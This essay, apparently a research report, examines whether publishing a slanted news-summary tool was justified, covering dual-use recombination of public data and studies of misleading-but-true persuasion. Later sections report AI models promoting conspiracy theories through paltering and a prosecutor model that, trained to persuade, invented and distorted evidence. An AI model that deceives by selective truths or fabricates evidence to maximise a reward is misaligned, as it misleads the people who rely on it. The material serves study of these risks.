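The researchers took photographs and captions from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post, and used software to search for a convincing but wrong photograph for each caption. The software searched in four ways. It looked for a similar subject by comparing the caption with photographs, or by comparing it with other captions. It also looked for the same person in a different situation, and for a similar scene from a different event. Once the software had converted the material into numbers, matching 400,000 captions took one to two hours on eight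 graphics processors.

Luo and colleagues then showed each of 200 image-caption pairs, half of them false, to five online workers, who were not allowed to use a search engine. The workers judged 96.2 percent of the genuine pairs correctly but only 35.0 percent of the false ones. For 31 of the 100 false pairs, all five workers were wrong. These figures probably overstate how easily people are fooled in ordinary life, because the workers were asked whether the image "could" belong to the caption, which invites a yes, and because a search would often have exposed the mismatch. They do show that automatic matches can look plausible.

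In the same paper, Luo and colleagues took a first step toward defence by releasing the dataset and training several detectors on it. One detector scored 66.5 percent on the same 200 pairs, about the same as the workers' 65.6 percent. They admitted that others could use the method to mass-produce misleading images. But they argued that it wouldn't immediately serve a targeted campaign, because an attacker would still have to write captions to suit the story, or generate them and accept worse matches.

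The reply is weaker for the Summarizer because Jachim and colleagues did not show its summaries to any readers. If the summaries barely affect anyone, defenders gain little by learning that a program can make them.

The reply also applies to attackers. If defenders hadn't realised that contextomy could be automated, some trolls presumably hadn't either, and they learned it from the paper too. That makes it harder to argue that publication gave attackers nothing. To keep both claims, the authors would have to assume that trolls think about automation more than moderators do. That is plausible, since trolls have a direct interest in saving labour, but the paper contains no evidence of it.

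Some evidence suggests that researchers who might build defences had given the subject little attention. *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023) compares choosing what matters in a summary to the way news outlets select quotes and aspects of a story, and describes itself as the first study to reveal political bias in summarisation models. Song and colleagues, also in 2023, called theirs the first study to detect headline quotes that distort a speaker's intention. Both papers came out two years after the Summarizer, which suggests that defenders had something to learn in 2021, but not that they learned it from Jachim and colleagues.

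### What followed

As of December 2026, no known work uses or answers the Summarizer paper. The computer science index dblp lists the paper, by Jachim and colleagues, only as a preprint, and searches for its title turn up copies and index entries. These searches can easily miss a paper that mentions it only in a reference list, so it may have had readers they did not reveal.

No misuse of the tool is publicly known either, but this is weak evidence that nobody has misused it. A troll has no reason to credit a preprint, and a journalist reporting on a slanted summary would be unlikely to name one. General-purpose models can now slant a summary on request, so even a confirmed case from recent years could rarely be traced to the 2021 method. Investigators might still find a one-sided summary of a neutral article suspicious, since the AI browsers that Xia and colleagues tested rarely added a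 slant.

Luo and colleagues' dataset of mismatched photographs had a much more visible reception. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a study of Nepali and English news, lists it among the early work that established the basis for this kind of detection. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training*, used it to test whether a detector still works on unfamiliar kinds of news, and *SAFE-MR* (2026) still used it as a benchmark in October 2026. This use demonstrates the dataset's value to researchers but doesn't show that any platform has become safer.

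One likely reason for the difference is that Luo and colleagues gave other researchers labelled examples and a score to beat. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly suggest that researchers can tilt a release towards defence by putting extra effort into defensive tools and publishing them. A set of slanted summaries, with readers' judgements of which ones misled them, might have done the same for the Summarizer. But there are other possible explanations, such as the larger existing community working on images.

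Work on misleading text has continued separately and supports the authors' expectation that remedies would be slow. Song and colleagues started from the journalistic rule that a quote in a headline must match one in the article. Trained annotators labeled 1,600 Korean headline quotes for the study, about half of which were distorted. The team's best detector reached an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 would mean finding every distorted quote with no false alarms.

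Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, took a broader approach, comparing what a message encourages readers to conclude with what the evidence supports. In one example, a post gives accurate poverty figures for the Trump and Biden presidencies but leaves out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes, so readers are likely to credit or blame the presidents for the whole change. Yi tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The models could often infer what a reader would conclude, but were much worse at identifying how the message misled, especially when it did so by leaving information out.

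Yi deliberately gave the models only the claim and some context, without the full evidence. Someone checking a summary of a news article, by contrast, can usually find the missing information in the article. Yi describes another dataset from 2026, MM-Misleading, which compares what a news preview suggests with what the full article supports. The same comparison would suit the Summarizer's output because it can expose a misleading omission even when every sentence is genuine.

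## Does recombining public sources add anything new?

The "nothing new" defence, which Jachim and colleagues came close to using for the Out-of-Context Summarizer, can mean at least three things. It can mean that a tool produces no new sentences, because everything it prints was already published. It can mean that the tool produces no information beyond what its sources contain. Or it can mean that the tool gives people no new ability, because they could already do the same things about as easily.

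Recombining public sources can make their contents easier to use or reveal something that no single source states. Suppose someone sorts a telephone directory by number instead of by name. The entries are the same, but a person with an unknown number can now find its owner in seconds instead of reading the whole book. Or suppose a traveller compares a bus timetable with a railway timetable and notices that the last bus leaves four minutes before the last train arrives. Neither timetable shows that passengers on that train will be stranded, but anyone who reads both can work it out.

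A tool that copies existing sentences word for word produces no new ones, but this is weak evidence that the tool is safe to publish. People may still learn something new from its output or use it to do something new.

### Two literatures that nobody had read together

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, introduced the idea of "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has yet published. His first example concerned fish oil and Raynaud's disease, a condition in which cold makes small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply.

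In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. For example, some researchers had found that a fatty acid in fish oil lowers the blood's viscosity (its thickness), and others had reported abnormally high viscosity in Raynaud's patients. Together, these findings suggested that fish oil might help the patients, which nobody had proposed in print.

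Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe a general pattern in which one group of articles shows that A affects B and another shows that B affects C, so someone who reads both could infer that A might affect C. They use citations to check whether anyone has already made the connection. If the two groups never cite each other, and no other article cites them together, probably nobody has considered them together in print.

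They expected such gaps to be common because scientists specialise, and the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of specialties. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 specialties and almost two million among 2,000.

A small controlled trial supported the fish-oil inference. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, reported that researchers at Albany Medical College had tested fish oil in 32 Raynaud's patients and concluded that it "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". This shows that combining published articles had produced a hypothesis worth testing. By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser had described seven such cases. In one, eleven indirect links connected magnesium deficiency to migraine, and more than a dozen research groups later reported supporting evidence.

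Two links don't prove a third, and Swanson and Smalheiser claimed only to be drawing attention to connections worth investigating. Most connections a program can find are unhelpful. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked the implied links for Raynaud's by how many intermediate connections they shared, fish oil came 1,025th. Someone with medical knowledge still had to pick it out, and Swanson and Smalheiser designed their own software to assist an expert for this reason. Choosing which published facts to combine was therefore a large part of the discovery.

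The method is also dual use. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists the use of viruses as weapons among the subjects Swanson studied with it.

### Putting names back on film ratings

Linking two sets of public records can reveal facts about a person that neither set reveals alone. Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to build a better recommendation system. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, compared these records with ratings that people had posted publicly on the Internet Movie Database. They identified the Netflix records of some known users, which revealed those users' apparent political preferences and other sensitive details.

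Their method scores every Netflix record by how well it fits what the searcher already knows about a person, such as a few films, the ratings and the rough dates. It then picks the record with the highest score, or none if no record fits well enough. This works because few people have watched the same films. Narayanan and Shmatikov measured the similarity of two records as

similarity = number of films on which they agree ÷ number of films that either person rated

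where agreeing means giving about the same rating at about the same time. If one person rated six films, another rated five, and they agree on the only three they have in common, their similarity is 3 ÷ 8. For the vast majority of subscribers, no other record in the dataset was similar at all.

A rough calculation shows why a few ratings are enough to identify a subscriber. Suppose a searcher knows three films that a subscriber rated, and one subscriber in 100 rated each of them. If people chose films independently, only one in a million would have rated all three, so a dataset of 500,000 subscribers would probably contain nobody else who had. People's tastes overlap, so the searcher may need more ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov say two to eight per person are needed, even if the dates are off by up to 14 days and some ratings are wrong.

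The Netflix records had no names, and the public profiles did not include the ratings people had kept private. Matching the two attached an identity to a private viewing history using only existing data. Researchers had earlier matched a Massachusetts hospital database with a public list of voters in a similar way. Individually harmless answers from a language model can likewise add up to something harmful.

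### True sentences and false conclusions

The Summarizer doesn't uncover hidden facts, and its summaries contain less information than the original articles. But readers can still draw conclusions that an article doesn't support. For example, the conservative summary of the election-funding article could leave readers thinking that the author approved of private donations. Each sentence in the summary is genuine, but readers are misled when they assume that nothing important was left out.

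Paltering is misleading someone with true statements. Suppose a cellar floods every January, and a buyer asks the seller whether it floods. If the seller replies that it was completely dry when the surveyor came in August, the statement is true, but it leads the buyer to believe that the cellar doesn't flood.

Philosophers commonly define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. Paltering doesn't meet this definition because the statement is true, so philosophers usually class it as misleading rather than lying. They disagree about whether it is less wrong. One argument that it is less wrong is that listeners are partly responsible for the conclusions they draw, and the buyer could have asked about January. The philosopher Jennifer Saul has argued that misleading is not in general better than lying. Someone who palters has the same aim as a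 liar and may produce the same false belief.

The argument about the listener's responsibility seems weaker for summaries, because people read them to avoid reading the whole article. A troll who posts selected sentences as "a summary" is also claiming that these are the main points. If the troll knows they aren't, this looks like an ordinary lie, even though every selected sentence is true.

The tool has no intentions, so whether its output counts as paltering depends on who posts it and why. Someone who shares a slanted summary in good faith isn't paltering.

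### The effort of looking

A collection of public facts can also give people a new ability just by saving them the work of collecting them. US courts considered this in a dispute over the criminal records of the Medico family. A state crime commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised-crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the criminal histories of four family members. The FBI released the files on three of them after they died, but refused to release any file it might have on the fourth, Charles Medico.

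The requesters wanted only information already on the public record, and an appeals court held that Medico had little privacy left to protect in it. All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to reverse that decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that there was "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a single computerised summary. The government said the scattered records had "practical obscurity", meaning that they were public but hard to find.

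Stevens gave several reasons for treating this obscurity as real protection. If the summaries had been freely available, nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for them. Forty-seven states restricted access to criminal-history summaries, even though the events they summarised were public. Stevens also read federal law as recognising that a compilation can affect privacy in a way that "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within".

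This sounds like the "security through obscurity" that software researchers distrust, but the protection lasts longer. Someone who finds a software flaw can use it against every unpatched copy of the program, while someone who finds one person's conviction in a county archive has to start again for the next person. Slanting news by hand also takes new work each time, because the troll has to read each article and choose the sentences, and the Summarizer removes most of that work.

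The ruling is narrower than its reasoning because it covered only what a federal agency had to release under the Freedom of Information Act. That law is intended to show citizens what their government is doing, and the Court thought a private citizen's criminal record revealed little about that. Stevens also distinguished the case from questions about what people may publish. In an earlier case, the Court had held that a state could not penalise someone for publishing a name taken from public records. The decision therefore allowed the FBI to refuse the request, but reporters could still visit the courthouses themselves.

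### Secret wholes with public parts

US secrecy rules also distinguish between a collection and its parts. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allowed officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship". That association had to meet the usual standards for secrecy, and the individual items could not already reveal it. The order covered only information that the government owned, produced or controlled, so it wouldn't apply to a university's news summariser. Its wording is still useful because it bases the decision on what the collection reveals rather than on whether the parts are public.

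It can be hard to decide when a collection becomes sensitive. *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) describes a hypothetical case in which the location of one American missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. It is unclear whether a list of 23 locations, or even 499, would be secret.

A similar problem arose in a real dispute, when a newspaper reporter asked the US Army for the resource ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Army regulations listed a single unit's ratings as unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set. A district court ordered it to do so, pointing out that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. In 1982 an appeals court sided with the Army, which had by then changed its regulations to make each unit's ratings confidential as well.

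Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, thought that officials should generally either classify individual items or leave the compilation unclassified. If a compilation reveals a secret, at least one of its items should have been classified. Otherwise an adversary can collect the items and assemble them, while the government pays for secrecy that doesn't work and makes people take its other secrets less seriously. Quist added that zeros always sum to zero, so if releasing each item does no damage, releasing all of them does no damage either.

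The argument about zeros doesn't work when the harm comes from a link between items, as it did with the Netflix ratings. Quist partly allowed for this by treating revealing associations separately, and wanted officials to consider everything an expert could infer from an item combined with all public information. That is hard to do because, as Narayanan and Shmatikov point out, someone publishing records of people's preferences can't know in advance what an adversary will already know about those people.

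Quist also disagreed that saving effort matters. A compiler who uses expert judgement, for example to choose reliable figures for a technical handbook, adds something of substance that may deserve protection, but one who only spends a lot of time gathering material does not, however useful the result. The Summarizer is hard to classify this way because it selects material as an editor would but requires no editorial skill from its user.

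Whether saved effort matters seems to depend on the adversary. Quist was worried about foreign governments, which can hire clerks to compile public sources. For a troll working alone in the evenings, saving an hour on each article could determine whether the project happens, so the Supreme Court's reasoning is probably the better guide to tools like the Summarizer.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

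In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that the article contained only information already in the public domain. The government disputed that. It also argued that it could censor public information if publishing it after it had been "drawn together, synthesized and collated" would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

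In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction against publishing the technical parts of Morland's article. He found that some of its concepts were not public, so the case was not purely about recombination. But he added that even if some of the information was public, Morland had needed skill to recognise what was relevant and to ask the right questions or guess correctly. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country work faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", although he did not think anyone could build a bomb from it, since that would take a large industry and many scientists.

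Warren used an example from the late 1930s to show how much time a mistaken approach can waste. French physicists working on nuclear chain reactions did not fully account for the fact that neutrons released by one fission could cause further fissions. The idea seems elementary now, but no nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year. Warren also observed that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one, even though the magazine considered the information relatively easy to obtain.

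The injunction lasted about six months. While it was in force, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers published it anyway. In September, the Madison Press Connection printed a letter about the bomb by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer. The next day, the government announced that it was dropping the case, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. By then the magazine had spent $150,000 on legal costs. It published Morland's article in November, and no higher court decided whether Warren had been right.

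Hansen's letter suggests that other people could have assembled the information, which weakens the case for suppressing Morland's article. But the lawsuit had publicised that there was something to find, and the writers may have had help. Babcock and O'Toole (1979), in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, reported that Energy Department officials suspected sympathetic scientists at government laboratories of helping them, although the writers insisted they had relied on public information.

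Warren's decision also depended heavily on the stakes. He reasoned that a mistaken ban on publication could be corrected later, but a nuclear war could not. A slanted news summary is far less dangerous, so one can accept his point about the skill of assembling information without accepting comparable secrecy for a summariser.

### Newspapers, reviews and search engines

A norm against recombining public information would apply to much ordinary work. Journalists compare company filings with court records. Scientists write literature reviews, and Quist's examples of compilations include technical handbooks and land ownership maps. Search engines select and order other people's pages, which saves users far more effort than the FBI's files would have saved the reporters.

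Recombining public sources can be useful for the same reasons it causes concern. Swanson's hypothesis was useful because nobody had put the articles together before. The reporters in the Medico case wanted to learn more about a company suspected of corruption, and practical obscurity protected Charles Medico as it would have protected anyone else. Appeals judge Kenneth Starr suggested that the public interest in a senior official's record could outweigh the privacy concerns, although there might be no such interest in an unknown neighbour's. The Supreme Court instead adopted a general rule for private citizens, which is simpler to apply but rules out considering why a particular person's record might matter.

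A narrower norm could cover only tools that select material in order to mislead. The Summarizer would clearly qualify, since its developers built it to imitate a troll. But its formula is also dual use. A teacher could run it on an opinion piece to show a class which sentences each side would likely quote. A researcher who wanted to avoid the norm could describe the same program as a teaching aid.

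### What a tool adds to what people already have

The marginal-risk test measures only the harm a tool adds, so it doesn't require deciding whether the tool recombines existing material or writes something new.

Jachim and colleagues summarised 147 political articles from The Hill. A liberal and a conservative version of each makes 294 summaries. If a practised troll needed ten minutes to read an article and pick out sentences for one summary, doing all of them by hand would take 49 hours. At five seconds each, the Summarizer would need about 25 minutes, saving more than 48 hours. An analyst who asked only whether the tool made something possible would conclude that it added nothing, because every summary could be produced without it.

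How much harm saving those hours does depends on what had been limiting the troll. A troll who wants a different summary of every article for each audience gains a lot, while one who wants a single misleading summary of the day's main story saves ten minutes. A troll with few followers may gain almost nothing in either case, because finding readers is the hard part.

The answer also depends on when the tool is released. In 2021, a troll without it could select text by hand or use an ordinary summariser, which had no setting for political slant. General-purpose models can now slant a summary on request, so releasing the same tool today would add very little, except perhaps a firmer guarantee that every sentence is copied from a source. But Jachim and colleagues made their decision in 2021, so the tool should be compared with what a troll could do then.

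## How much can true material mislead when it is selected to do so?

The Out-of-Context Summarizer saves a troll hours of work, but this matters only if slanted summaries change what readers believe. Its developers never showed the summaries to readers, so the evidence has to come from studies of other material that is true but misleading. The largest of these studies is about vaccine news on Facebook.

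### Vaccine news on Facebook

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) compares stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged stories that still implied COVID-19 vaccines were dangerous. Americans saw both kinds in early 2021, when the vaccines were new. Many of the unflagged stories came from mainstream newspapers.

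The researchers reasoned that a story changes behaviour on a large scale only if many people see it and it persuades them. To measure persuasion, they showed headlines from 130 vaccine stories to participants in experiments involving 18,725 people, and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health reliably predicted its effect. The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links, and combined each prediction with the number of Facebook users who had seen the link.

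Flagged stories did more damage per view than unflagged sceptical ones, but few people saw them. Flagged links received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, while unflagged sceptical stories received hundreds of millions. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports estimates that flagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user and unflagged sceptical stories lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

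A rough calculation explains the smaller number. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so 8.7 million views is about one view for every 27 users. In the experiments, false claims about the vaccine lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 1.5 points, which averages to about 0.06 points per user.

One Chicago Tribune article had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. Its headline said a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccine and that the CDC was investigating. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a link on social media probably never open it.

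These are estimates of what people said they intended to do, and nobody observed whether they got vaccinated. An exploratory analysis suggested that, without the sceptical content, as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated. That estimate also depends on a headline's effect lasting outside an experiment. Unflagged content isn't necessarily true. Sites with low credibility ratings received 5.1 percent of the views and flagged links only 0.3 percent, so fact-checkers had left much material from unreliable sites unflagged.

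The study also doesn't show what a troll could achieve, because the Tribune's editors presumably wanted clicks and weren't trying to discourage vaccination. Most of the estimated harm came from the size of the newspaper's audience. A troll could use the Summarizer to produce a misleading summary in seconds, but the tool wouldn't provide an audience of 50 million readers.

### Real articles in support of false stories

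People who do want to mislead can pass such articles around. Goel, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, give the example of a Washington Post headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was true. Suppose that 900 people out of 1,000 are vaccinated, and that the disease kills 1 in 100 of them but 5 in 100 of the others. Nine vaccinated people and five unvaccinated people die. Most of the dead were vaccinated, even though vaccination cut the risk by four fifths. Anyone who wanted to argue that the vaccine didn't work could post the headline without adding a word. (The Post later replaced it.)

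Goel and colleagues looked for this pattern in the news links that a panel of more than 1.6 million American Twitter users shared between May 2018 and November 2021. They compared mainstream articles that tended to be popular with users who also shared articles from sites that regularly publish falsehoods against other articles from the same mainstream outlets. They used software to reduce every text to short statements of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine kill people", and to count how many of an article's statements recurred in fake news or appeared in claims that fact-checkers had rejected.

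Articles that people shared alongside fake news contained 0.94 of these statements on average, compared with 0.58 for other articles. The second figure mostly reflects the phrases that any two news reports on the same subject will share. After the researchers accounted for the political leaning of each article's audience, the odds of finding such a statement were still about 1.24 times as high in the first group. Of the 18 comparisons they ran with different outlets and lists of statements, 17 showed a significant difference.

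An article that contains a matching statement isn't necessarily misleading, since it may mention the claim to debunk it. The pattern also doesn't show why people shared an article. Goel and colleagues therefore read some of the articles, including nine from liberal outlets that contained statements such as "vaccinated people spread disease". Three of the nine had oversimplified headlines. One, from The Hill, was "Top health expert says vaccinated people are spreading delta variant". The article said only that vaccinated people might still be able to catch and transmit the virus, and that experts were encouraging more vaccination. Other articles were old reports of past vaccine failures that users had reposted to make a point about current vaccines.

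The Hill also published most of the articles that Jachim and colleagues slanted with the Summarizer. The Twitter users did not need software because a headline is already a very short selection from an article, and someone else had written it.

Quotations can have a similar effect. *The effects of one-sided quotation in extracted quotes on issue perception*, a thesis on quotes that newspapers print separately from the story, summarises experiments from the 1990s in which quotations changed how readers perceived an issue. Readers often paid more attention to the quotations than to statistics. A summary that keeps a vivid quotation and omits the figures could therefore mislead even a reader who would have understood them.

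### Arguing for a conspiracy theory with accurate claims

Headline studies can't easily separate the effect of a story's truth from the effects of its other features. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came closer by varying a language model's instructions (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had each person discuss it with a model that argued for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

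Three of the four experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first used a version without safeguards, the second used the ordinary version, and the third used the ordinary version with an instruction to argue only with accurate and truthful claims.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | False claims when arguing for it | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
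| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | 26.5% | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 |
| Told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 |

The instruction cut the model's power to promote a conspiracy theory by more than half and hardly affected its power to argue against one. Part of that drop came from the conversations, about 15 percent of the total, in which the model did not argue for the theory. In these, it often began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was between seven and eight points, or 64 percent of the ordinary version's effect.

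Without most of its lies, the model therefore had about a third less effect in those conversations. This comparison may overstate how persuasive accurate claims are, since the model probably gave up most often on the theories with the least genuine evidence. The remaining 5.9 percent of false claims could also have contributed, although belief still rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute the effect to paltering, in which the model emphasised suggestive facts, left out context, or put true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

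In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Three newer models that were allowed to invent evidence raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The share of participants willing to post in support of the theory rose by at most nine points with any of them, and none of these increases was statistically significant. This is mild evidence against one of Jachim and colleagues' worries, that people who believe a slanted summary will spread it in good faith. However, people may be embarrassed to post about chemtrails but not to post a summary of a news article.

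### How many facts, and how many of them true

Other experiments suggest that people respond to the number of facts in an argument and have little chance to check them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that the number of checkable claims was the best predictor of how far a model changed people's political views. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were rated as true, but the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that when researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Extra training that made some models about five points more accurate did not make them noticeably more or less persuasive.

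The same holds for human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of checkable claims helped predict which people were more persuasive. Counting only the accurate claims predicted this less well than counting all of them.

If quantity matters this much, someone who uses only genuine material is limited by the number of true sentences that favour a false conclusion, whereas a liar can always make up more. A tool that summarises one article will quickly run out of such sentences. One that searches thousands of articles would have many more to choose from, although the Summarizer wasn't built to do that.

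In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models that chose their own tactics made false statements in 51 percent of the conversations in which they tried to persuade someone, and technically true but misleading statements in 37 percent. In one analysis, the odds of success were 58 percent higher when models used true but misleading statements, but in another, flattery was the only tactic that predicted success.

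### A prosecutor with a list of evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when training rewards a model for persuading. The study used 1,221 cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published trials run from 1674 to 1913. One language model, acting as prosecutor, received a numbered list of the real evidence and had three turns to convince a judge. Another model played the judge and estimated the probability of guilt after each turn. The prosecutor had instructions to reveal evidence strategically but be honest about it, yet its training rewarded almost nothing except a rise in the judge's estimate.

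Before training, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised a sceptical judge's estimate from 10 percent to about 59 percent on average. After training, it raised the estimate to about 96 percent, but it also invented more than six pieces of evidence per case, up from about one. In one theft case, from a collection of trials that ends in 1913, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house.

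Distortion of the real evidence also increased. The same prosecutor said a stolen bag had been hidden in a room only one defendant could enter. But according to the evidence list, the key was on the outside of the door, and another woman in the house had admitted carrying the bag into the front room.

We can't tell from the experiment whether one-sided selection also increased, because the rules allowed it. A prosecutor could leave out everything that favoured the defendant, and the researchers accepted framing and appeals to existing beliefs. They also didn't count an aggressive conclusion as distortion if the prosecutor had described the evidence correctly. But the prosecutor had a list of genuine evidence to choose from and still learned to invent more, which suggests that selection alone was not the easiest way to win.

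Inventing evidence was unusually effective in this set-up because Wei and colleagues told the judge that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that anything it revealed was true. Those instructions gave the judge no reason to question the video, but a human juror would have one, as would anyone who could see the evidence list.

A program that can only copy sentences cannot start inventing material like this, whatever settings its user chooses. This limits the harm it can do and is the best argument for treating it more leniently than a model that writes freely.

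### When the readers are language models

People increasingly get their news through models that read and summarise it, so it also matters whether true but misleading material deceives the models. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter.

Three copies of a model built each set of posts. The first drafted a story that supported a rumour using truthful material, the second arranged the story into a series of posts, and the third checked the posts against the original records and asked for changes. The posts never stated the rumour as fact. For example, one set about the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the scene when the attack began and later reported that he had died. The posts did not give the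 order of the deaths, but a model that read them concluded that Merabet was the first victim and rated its confidence in its interpretation at 92 percent.

Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65 percent of the rumours. Second opinions helped little. When five copies of a model read the same posts and voted, the majority still accepted 60 to 75 percent of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model that reviewed the posts and all five reports accepted 58 to 70 percent.

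The way the posts were assembled made a large difference. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure succeeded 77 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for a single model with a single prompt. The Summarizer is cruder than either. It scores each sentence separately and doesn't select sentences to support a particular conclusion, so it would probably do worse than the full procedure at planting a specific belief.

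Hu and colleagues also removed individual posts from sets that had already misled readers. Deleting the most influential post changed the reader's verdict in about 16 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for a random post. Adding the influential post to ordinary coverage of the same event did not consistently change belief. A moderator who removed only the most harmful post would therefore usually fail to undo the effect, which depends mostly on the combination of posts.

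The study counts a reader as wrong for accepting a claim that no single post establishes, though some of those rumours may have been true. It also involved no human readers, who might notice a gap that a model fills in, or might be too busy to notice.

### Copied words and rewritten ones

In the experiments on conspiracy theories, trials and rumours, models composed new text about real facts. The Facebook and Twitter studies involved journalists' own words, but no program had selected them. None of these studies showed people summaries that software had assembled from copied sentences, or measured what happened to readers after someone published a tool for making them.

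The chatbot results probably overstate what a copying tool could do, because a chatbot can answer objections and adjust its wording to each person, which a copied summary can't. On the other hand, copied sentences carry a newspaper's name, which may make them more persuasive.

Which defences can work also depends on whether the text is copied or rewritten. A detector like Grover's might catch a rewritten article, but it can't catch copied sentences. Fact-checkers have a similar problem because they usually check one claim at a time.

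A checker has to compare the conclusion with the whole source to catch a misleading selection. *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) collects 184 arguments that cite a genuine scientific publication in support of a false health claim. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The cited study found that a related drug, chloroquine, reduced infection with a different coronavirus, and it did not test the drug in people. The most common fault was leaving out critical information, partly because the annotators used that label when no other fitted.

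These comparisons take skill. Arguments in the collection had 2.4 separate gaps on average, and a single annotator found about 73 percent of the gaps that the group eventually listed, even with a published fact-check to work from. Judges in the study of AI assistants had more trouble. They agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other tactic they labelled, scoring 0.36 and 0.44 on two measures where 1 is perfect agreement.

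Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) give the selective use of facts as their example of when there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. Lawyers and columnists routinely select facts to support a case, and most people don't consider this deceptive as long as they know which side the lawyer or columnist is on.

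### Countermeasures

Telling people the writer's purpose seems to help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found, as its full title states, that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces persuasion. A law could require a company to disclose that intent, but a troll who presents a slanted summary as neutral won't volunteer it.

Correction worked well in the conspiracy experiments. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. With the ordinary version, belief fell by 15.4 points and also ended below its starting level. But these corrections came immediately and could rebut specific false claims. A slanted summary contains none, so a correction would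 have to supply what the summary omitted. Readers could also find the missing context by opening the article, although none of these studies tested whether prompting them to do so changes their beliefs.

Developers can limit what their own models will do. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied 88 to 97 percent of the time. Wei and colleagues found that penalties during training cut their prosecutors' use of unacceptable tactics by more than half, but distortion of the facts was harder to remove than pressure on the judge. Teaching the models to recognise invented evidence made them nearly perfect at spotting it but hardly changed how often they used it. None of these measures affects a small program like the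 Summarizer, which runs on its user's computer and doesn't need a language model.

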